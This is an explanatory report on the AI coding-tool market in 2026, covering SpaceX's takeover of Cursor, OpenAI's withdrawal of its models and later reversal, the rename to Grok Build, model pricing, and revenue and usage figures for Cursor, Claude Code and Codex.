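On the day the purchase closed, Anysphere told customers it would have access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world", as quoted in The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. Anysphere said these chips, which train and run AI models, would help it build models that were stronger and cheaper to run. This continued the strategy behind Composer, with far more computing power.

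### Why did OpenAI decide to withdraw its models?

Two weeks later, on 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end its contract to supply models to Cursor. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after another company took control of Anysphere. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI proposed 12 November as the final day, which was the longest notice the contract allowed. Cursor could keep offering the existing GPT models until then but wouldn't get any new ones, including Astra, which OpenAI was about to release.

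OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, and gave two examples from Musk's other companies:

- Twitter, which later became part of SpaceX, broke a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it.
- xAI broke OpenAI's terms of service, as Musk admitted under oath in 2026.

The second example involved distillation, which means training one model on another's output. According to Benzinga, Musk had testified that xAI used OpenAI's models this way to train Grok.

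Distillation was a plausible worry with Cursor. When a developer uses GPT in Cursor, the request and reply pass through Cursor's harness. These exchanges, with a record of which changes developers kept, would be useful for training a competing coding model. Anysphere had been able to collect them for years while it trained Composer, and OpenAI had still kept supplying it with models. OpenAI objected to the new owner, and its statement praised Cursor's team and product.

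OpenAI also said that as its models became more capable, it had become more accountable for how customers used them. It linked this to an earlier announcement about Astra's abilities in cyberattack and defence.

The decision also benefited OpenAI commercially. The market research firm IDC (2026) argued that it strengthened Codex by removing a leading alternative harness for OpenAI's models, and that it would push other companies to tie their models more closely to their own harnesses. But OpenAI was letting its subscribers use their plans in several other companies' tools that summer, and its distrust of Musk better explains why it singled out Cursor. Musk had also just lost a $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI because the jury found that he had filed it too late.

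Cursor had little legal protection against losing OpenAI's models. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that European Union rules make it easier for customers to leave a cloud provider, but don't help customers whose provider stops serving them.

As a workaround, developers could have entered a key from their own OpenAI account and kept using supported models in Cursor at API prices. A company with hundreds of developers would then have had a second contract and a second bill, and lost much of the convenience of buying every model through Cursor.

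### Was OpenAI only 5% of Cursor's traffic?

Musk responded on X, "I couldn't care less", and called OpenAI's leaders untrustworthy. Michael Truell, by then a SpaceX executive, was more conciliatory. He said the company was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter, as Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. He also said Cursor had treated OpenAI's platform as neutral infrastructure for years, according to Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Collab Following SpaceX Acquisition*.

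Truell also said that OpenAI accounted for only about 5% of Cursor's use, but reports differ on what he was counting. *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Model Supply After SpaceX's $60 Billion Acquisition* (Hart, 2026) reports 5% of AI traffic, while *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (Moon, 2026) reports 5% of customers.

The difference matters because one developer can use several models. If 40% of customers each used GPT for an eighth of their work, and all customers did the same amount of work, GPT would account for only 5% of traffic, but losing it would affect 40% of customers. GPT could also account for more than 5% of spending, since it costs several times as much per task as Composer.

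Truell had a reason to make the loss sound small, and Anysphere doesn't appear to have published figures to check his claim against. If the 5% is a share of traffic, Cursor could probably have kept running most of its agents without OpenAI, but that doesn't tell us how many customers would have left. A company choosing a tool for several years may want access to GPT even if its developers currently prefer Claude, because OpenAI's next model might be better.

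### Why did Anthropic stay?

Anthropic had more reason than OpenAI to see Cursor as a threat, since Claude Code had been Cursor's main competitor all year. In 2025, Anthropic had cut Windsurf's access to Claude because OpenAI was reportedly buying the company. But within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic cofounder Tom Brown said Anthropic would add computing power for Claude in Cursor.

The most likely explanation is that Anthropic had become a customer of SpaceX. In May 2026, before SpaceX exercised its option, Anthropic agreed to rent capacity at Colossus, less than three months after Musk had called the company "evil". *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026) reports that Anthropic had been struggling to meet demand for Claude Code and its Opus models, and loosened its usage limits as soon as it announced the deal.

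The Windsurf decision fits this explanation, because Anthropic had blamed it partly on a shortage of computing power. SpaceX was now easing that shortage, so cutting off Cursor would have put Anthropic in conflict with a company it relied on to run Claude.

| Company | What it did for Cursor in 2026 | How else it was connected to SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Kept supplying Claude and promised more capacity | Rented computing power from SpaceX |
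| Google | Kept supplying its models | Had a similar computing agreement |
| OpenAI | Announced a withdrawal, then reversed it | Had fought Musk in court |

Anthropic and Google could expect trouble with a supplier if they withdrew their models from Cursor, while OpenAI had no reported agreement of this kind to protect. This pattern rests on only three companies, and none of them is known to have cited supplier relations as a reason. Anthropic could also expect to sell more Claude usage through Cursor if GPT models were no longer available there.

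The arrangement made Anthropic a safer supplier for Cursor than it had been for Windsurf, but that depended on Anthropic being short of capacity. If Anthropic built or rented enough elsewhere, it would have less reason to keep supplying a competitor.

### What happened on 12 November?

OpenAI extended its 12 November deadline for cutting off Cursor's access, and at the end of the month it still hadn't announced a new date.

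On 2 December, OpenAI and SpaceX announced a new agreement that replaced the planned withdrawal. In *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, Constantin (2026) reports that the agreement keeps OpenAI's models in the product and will make Astra available to more developers and businesses. SpaceX said the product now offered the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra.

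OpenAI said the agreement had stronger protections for how others could use its models and their output, and that technical progress by both companies had made the agreement possible. This supports OpenAI's original explanation, because better safeguards wouldn't have changed its mind if it had mainly wanted to weaken a competitor to Codex. But the companies didn't explain what the safeguards were, and money or a truce between the two sides may also have played a part.

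The 5% seems to have mattered to SpaceX. Musk had claimed not to care about losing OpenAI's models, but SpaceX negotiated for three months to keep them and accepted new restrictions in return.

Cursor's users apparently went without OpenAI's newest models for part of the autumn, while Codex users had them. Even a temporary gap was a disadvantage for Cursor, because its main attraction was a choice of the best models. The announcement didn't say how long the new agreement would last.

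### Why Cursor became Grok Build

At a company meeting in early August, shortly before the purchase closed, Anysphere's leaders told staff they would probably phase out the Cursor brand for new products, according to Kay in *Cursor Maps Out Branding, Other Changes as SpaceX Acquisition Nears*. They had no immediate plan to rename existing tools, which one person said included the coding assistant.

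SpaceX renamed it less than four months later, on 30 November. It already had a terminal agent called Grok Build, so the new name covered two products:

| Part of the product | Before 30 November | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop app | Cursor | Grok Build, with the same editor and existing agent sessions |
| SpaceX's terminal agent | Grok Build, with its own harness | Grok Build, with Cursor's harness and the old interface |
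| Name to mention in Slack or GitHub | @Cursor | @Build, from 7 December |

The desktop app also got the rewritten Agents Window. SpaceX announced no changes to prices or plans, and companies' existing scripts for controlling Cursor kept working.

SpaceX kept its brand but replaced its harness with Cursor's, which suggests it thought Anysphere's software was better. The terminal agent also gained a wider choice of models, including Anthropic's, Google's and several open-weight ones. Its users can import their Claude Code settings and continue conversations they started in Claude Code or Codex, according to *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site ifeng. These features make it easier for developers to leave either competitor.

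The new name may still put some customers off. Ehsan writes that developers had liked Cursor partly because it seemed neutral among models, and that a Grok label could make them expect to be locked in to SpaceX's models. Someone who wants a tool mainly for using Claude might not think to look for it in a product called Grok Build.

### Can a model maker's coding tool be neutral?

Truell said the company was "continuing to double down" on offering a choice of models. It has a commercial reason to follow through, because customers who came for that choice could move to Claude Code, Codex or an open-source harness if it disappeared. In its first months as owner, SpaceX also added rival models to its terminal agent and made a deal to keep OpenAI's models. It would have had little reason to do either if it planned to make customers use Grok.

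Cursor wasn't fully neutral before the purchase either. Anysphere made its own model, Composer, promoted it alongside Cursor 3 and gave customers a larger usage allowance for it than for Claude or GPT.

But Cursor can offer every model and still favour its owner's. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the product's documentation, Cursor's paid plans had a separate allowance by July for what the company called first-party models: Composer 2.5, Grok 4.5 and Auto, the mode in which Cursor picks the model. When Grok 4.6 came out in August, it joined the same allowance and was half price for a week. It was also exempt from the Cursor Token Rate, an extra charge on tokens in team plans, according to Tech Dev Notes.

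The newest subscriptions went further, because they include no usage of other companies' models at all. The cost of the long job used earlier to price Composer, with 2 million tokens of input and 100,000 of output, shows how large the effect is. Ignoring prompt caching, the job costs:

| Model | API price of the job | Extra cost to a new subscriber with allowance left |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | $4.60 | nothing |
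| GPT-5.6 Sol | $13.00 | $13.00 |

At least part of the price difference reflects real costs. Grok 4.6 is also cheaper at API prices, and SpaceX can include it in a plan for the cost of running it, while it has to pay OpenAI for GPT. An independent Cursor would have faced the same costs, and Cursor favoured Composer for the same reason before the purchase. Either way, developers have to decide whether GPT is good enough to justify an extra $13.

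Auto is harder for developers to judge than a model they choose themselves, whose price and results they can compare with others. With Auto, they have to trust Cursor to pick the best model for the job and not the most profitable one for SpaceX. There is no public evidence that Auto favours Grok unfairly, but outsiders would find it hard to tell.

SpaceX may also care less than Anysphere did about losing Cursor customers. Ehsan reports that Cursor brought in $608 million between the purchase and the end of September. That was 8% of the SpaceX AI division's revenue for the quarter, although SpaceX owned Cursor for only about half the quarter. Upsetting customers who wanted Claude could have put an independent Anysphere out of business, but SpaceX could accept losing some of them if the change made Grok more successful.

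In December 2026, Cursor still offered other companies' models, but its pricing favored some models over others. It gave developers a wider choice of models than Claude Code or Codex did. SpaceX can't guarantee that choice by itself, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each decide whether to keep supplying a company that also competes with them.

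## Did developers choose Cursor after the launch?

Customers spent more on Cursor after April 2026, and by September its revenue was running at more than twice the February level. But Claude Code's revenue and Codex's user numbers grew much faster, so Cursor probably ended the summer with a smaller share of a larger market. Many developers used more than one of the three. The published figures don't show how much of Cursor's growth came from Cursor 3.

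### Revenue and users after April

The available figures for Cursor and Claude Code are mostly for revenue, while those for Codex are for users:

| 2026 | Cursor's revenue, per year | Claude Code's revenue, per year | Codex's weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | over $2 billion | about $2.5 billion | under 1 million |
| Around the start of April | – | over $6 billion | 3 million |
| Late April | – | over $10 billion | 4 million |
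| May | $3 billion | – | – |
| June | – | over $14 billion | over 5 million |
| Mid-July | – | – | 9 million, with ChatGPT Work |
| August | – | – | 20 million, probably with ChatGPT Work |
| Mid-August to September | about $4.6 billion | – | – |

Bloomberg reported Cursor's $3 billion run rate on 21 May. The last Cursor figure is a full-year projection from the $608 million that Cursor brought in during its first 48 days under SpaceX. The $608 million appears to come from SpaceX's accounts, which makes it more reliable than a run rate from an anonymous source. It may include money from Graphite, a code-review company that Anysphere agreed to buy in December 2025.

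SpaceX's headline results are much less informative about Cursor. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that revenue in the company's AI division rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third. The division also rents computing power to Anthropic and Google, and Cursor accounted for only about 12% of the increase.

Cursor's run rate was about four fifths of Claude Code's in February and probably no more than a third by September. The Claude Code figures come from *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

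Claude Code's growth then slowed. The data firm TickerTrends estimated that Claude Code grew by 5.2% in the four weeks to 10 August, while Codex grew by 20.8%. The Chinese news site Huxiu suggests that Claude Code was running out of developers who were easy to win over.

### How many people used Codex?

Codex reached 4 million weekly users in April, two weeks after OpenAI announced 3 million, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's Codex hits 4 million weekly active users*. On 2 June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put the number above 5 million. About 20% of them were knowledge workers, who mostly used Codex for work such as reports and spreadsheets. That leaves about 4 million developers, and OpenAI said the number of knowledge workers was growing more than three times as fast.

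From July the count is much harder to interpret. On 9 July, OpenAI moved the Codex app into ChatGPT's desktop app and introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for research and office tasks. It then began announcing a combined user count for both products, which rose from 6 million on 12 July to 9 million on 16 July. 凤凰网's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't explain what made a user "active", and that outsiders couldn't tell how many were ChatGPT users trying an agent for the first time.

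OpenAI also encouraged people to use its products more by resetting everyone's usage limits as it passed each million users and suspending the five-hour limit on paid plans. Anthropic responded to the growth by raising Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%. 董 reports in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that the increase came within hours of OpenAI announcing 7 million users.

The head of Codex announced 20 million users in August. This is probably also a combined number, because internal OpenAI figures obtained by CNBC show about 20 million weekly users across its coding and work agents. Codex clearly gained many developers in the spring, but the later totals can't be compared with a count of programmers using Cursor.

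### What each measure counts

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | How much customers pay | How many people use the product, and what they get for the money |
| Weekly users | How many people use it at least once a week | How much they use it, and whether they pay |
| Survey answers | What people say they use, including at work on private code | How heavily they use it, and the views of people who don't answer |
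| Traces in public code | Work that an agent signed or a project set up for an agent | Private code, and agents that leave no signature |
| Tokens | How much text the models processed | How many people were involved, and how much useful work they got |

A developer who tries Codex once a week on a $20-a-month plan counts as one weekly user. A corporate developer whose Claude Code bill is $273 a month, the spring 2026 average given earlier, also counts as one but brings in nearly 14 times as much revenue. Enterprise customers provided more than half of Claude Code's revenue, according to Amplifying's *Claude Code*, so its revenue could be far ahead of Codex's even if it had fewer users.

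A run rate can overstate annual revenue when customers pay by usage. If a large customer spends heavily on a migration in one month, the run rate multiplies that spending by twelve, even if the customer never repeats it.

*Developer AI Spending Data* shows that the ranking of coding agents can change with the measure used. It summarises records from 572 developers who had installed tokscale, a program that tracks how much they use coding agents. The data appears to date from around the launch of Cursor 3, since the newest models mentioned are Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

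| Product | Developers who used it | Share of total use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 502 | 21.6% |
| Codex CLI | 393 | 50.7% |
| OpenCode | 390 | 19.5% |
| Cursor | 55 | 2.8% |

Claude Code had the most users, but Codex had more than twice as much use. OpenAI's models processed 56.8% of the tokens, compared with 34.8% for Anthropic's, but Anthropic received 54.1% of the spending, compared with 42.4% for OpenAI.

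Cursor came last among these products on both measures. But people who install a program to track terminal agents mostly work in the terminal, so they are a poor sample for judging an editor.

### Why did Claude Code have 88.9% of the tokens in one count?

A different tracker, CostHawk, produced nearly the opposite result. Its ranking of 100 heavy users at the end of May 2026 gave Claude Code 88.9% of the tokens, Codex 11.1% and Cursor almost nothing. 虎嗅网's *Codex500万用户福利被怼“作秀* (2026) reports the details:

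| Product | Tokens | Share of tokens | People who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 369.7 billion | 88.9% | 96 |
| Codex | 46.2 billion | 11.1% | 43 |
| Cursor | about 770,000 | about 0% | 2 |

Codex had 11% of the tokens, but 43% of the people used it. The heaviest user consumed 52.5 billion tokens, more than all the Codex use in the ranking. If that person had used far fewer, the token shares could have been quite different without anyone changing tools.

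The products also use different numbers of tokens for the same work. In one developer's test, Codex used about 72,000 tokens to connect a project to the design program Figma, and Claude Code used about 235,000 for the same request. If two developers each did that task, one in each product, Claude Code would account for 77% of the tokens but only half the users and half the work. This is only one task, but it shows that a product can gain token share by using tokens less efficiently.

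Cursor's total is so low that the tracker probably missed most of its use. A single benchmark task in Cursor took about 1.4 million tokens, nearly twice what the ranking recorded for its two Cursor users combined. CostHawk's *Anonymized AI Tools Leaderboard* includes figures that its software reads from files on users' computers, which people have to choose to share. It may well miss work that Cursor's cloud agents do on remote machines. Cursor also grew fastest in the ranking that month, by 100%, but its total was too small for that growth to be meaningful.

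People who compete on a public leaderboard for using the most tokens aren't typical developers. viberank's *State of AI coding spend*, which covers 800 developers, warns that its records are overwhelmingly from Claude Code because the leaderboard began as a ranking of Claude Code users. These counts can help show how heavy users work, but they can't establish any product's market share.

### Using several tools at once

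The two trackers rank different products first, but both recorded many people using more than one. In CostHawk's ranking, 56 people used only Claude Code, 3 used only Codex, 1 used only Cursor and 40 used several tools. Since 96 people in total used Claude Code and 43 used Codex, all 40 must have used both Claude Code and Codex.

The overlap appears even greater in the tokscale data. If all the user counts come from the same 572 people, at least 323 of them, or 56%, used both Claude Code and Codex. Viberank classes only about 9% of its developers as using several agents, but it had just begun to accept records from agents other than Claude Code. Most developers don't track their tokens, so the true share among all developers could be lower than any of these figures or somewhere between them.

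Developers quoted by 虎嗅网 give practical reasons for combining tools:

- One uses Claude while Americans are asleep, then switches to Codex when Claude slows down.
- Another plans a change with Claude Opus, has Codex write it, and returns to Claude to tidy the result.
- An engineer with 20 years' experience has one agent propose a design and the other criticise it.
- Several switch when they reach a usage limit.

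These people would all count as users of both products, and none has exactly chosen one over the other. Their reasons are also a problem for Cursor, which sells switching between Claude and GPT in one place. These developers got the same variety by paying for the model makers' own products, probably because the subscriptions were a better deal for heavy use.

Agents also work on each other's code. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026) examined 519 pull requests in which CodeRabbit, an automated code reviewer, proposed fixes between May and October. In 81 of them (16%), CodeRabbit was fixing work that credited another agent, such as Claude, Cursor or Codex.

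Developers can use Claude Code inside Cursor, either in its terminal or as an extension. On 29 October 2026, an attacker exploited this by placing forged copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension marketplace, according to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*. The copies were available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received them.

A developer who pays for Cursor mainly as a place to run Claude Code adds to both products' revenue. This is better for Anysphere than losing the customer, but it shows little demand for Cursor's own agents.

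### What public code shows

Robbes and colleagues measured adoption without asking anyone to install a tracker. They searched 128,018 projects on GitHub for traces of coding agents, up to 21 February 2026:

1. They looked for files that configure an agent or give it instructions. They found these in 12.08% of projects.
2. They examined the saved changes in the remaining projects for an agent's signature, such as a line naming Claude as co-author. This identified another 10% or so of all projects.
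3. Together these gave an estimate of 22.2%, with a high estimate of 28.66%.

More than a fifth of these projects had adopted agents by about six weeks before Cursor 3 came out. Large, mature projects had adopted them about as often as small ones, although younger projects were more likely to. The study shows that the market was already growing quickly when Anysphere launched Cursor 3, but not whether developers liked the product.

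Its method is better at finding agents in general than at comparing products. Claude Code reads instructions from CLAUDE.md, a file that identifies the product. Codex originally used AGENTS.md, but Cursor, Copilot and several others now read the same file, so a project that contains it could be using any of them. Users can also turn off the signatures. Autocomplete leaves no trace, so the method would miss a Cursor user who writes most of the code by hand with autocomplete.

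The analyst firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Claude Code had written 4% of public commits on GitHub, according to Amplifying. An agent's share of projects can be larger than its share of commits, because a project with 1,000 commits counts as an adopter if the agent wrote just one of them.

### What did Cursor's users complain about?

The largest study of opinion on Cursor also covers only the period before Cursor 3. In *Developer Experiences with Cursor AI-native IDE*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2026) analysed 14,714 posts on Cursor's forum from August 2023 to November 2025. They read 1,000 posts to develop the categories, then had a GPT model sort the rest and label each one positive, neutral or negative. The model's tone labels matched the researchers' own 81% of the time.

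| Topic | Posts | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud agents and long jobs | 269 | 26% | 35% |
| Editor and coding experience | 959 | 13% | 55% |
| Billing and credits | 1,140 | 7% | 48% |
| Reliability of agents | 395 | 7% | 81% |

Posts about cloud agents were less negative than posts about the editor, which gives some support to Anysphere's decision to build Cursor 3 around agents. The comparison is rough, because the few people who used cloud agents in 2025 were probably enthusiasts. The complaints about reliability are more worrying for Cursor 3. They include agents that got stuck in loops or ignored instructions, and a developer who runs several such agents at once has to intervene more often.

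Xue and colleagues also found that complaints shifted over time from login and setup problems to price and reliability. A new window for managing agents wouldn't have solved either of the later problems, and the launch version of Cursor 3 made worktrees less reliable.

As with the worktree complaints, forum posts don't represent Cursor's customers as a whole. Over the same period, the share of posts describing Cursor as the writer's main editor rose from 13% to 26.6%, so many of the people complaining about Cursor were presumably still using it.

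### Was the growth due to Cursor 3?

Cursor's revenue shows no clear change when Cursor 3 came out. The run rate rose by about $1 billion in the three months before February 2026 and by about another $1 billion in the three months to May. It then rose somewhat faster, by roughly $1.6 billion in the three and a half months to early September. That last figure comes from comparing a reported run rate with revenue from accounts, so the faster pace may not be real.

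Several other events in the same months could each have attracted customers who never opened the Agents Window. Composer 2 came out two weeks before Cursor 3 and Composer 2.5 six weeks after it, and both made long agent jobs much cheaper. The SpaceX agreement in April may have reassured companies that Cursor would survive. Grok 4.5 came out in July and Grok 4.6 in August.

Price increases could raise Cursor's revenue without attracting any new developers. The consulting firm that negotiated its renewal paid 25% more for the same usage, with no new developers. Cheaper models can lower revenue, because a customer who moves jobs from Opus to Composer spends less unless the lower price leads them to run many more jobs.

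The whole market was also growing. Claude Code's run rate quadrupled between February and the end of April, while Cursor's rose by about half over a similar period. With its old interface, Cursor might have grown just as much, or it might have lost customers.

Anysphere could have separated these effects by giving the Agents Window to randomly chosen customers first, then checking whether they stayed longer and used Cursor more than other customers. It doesn't appear to have published such a test, or even the number of customers who use the window regularly.
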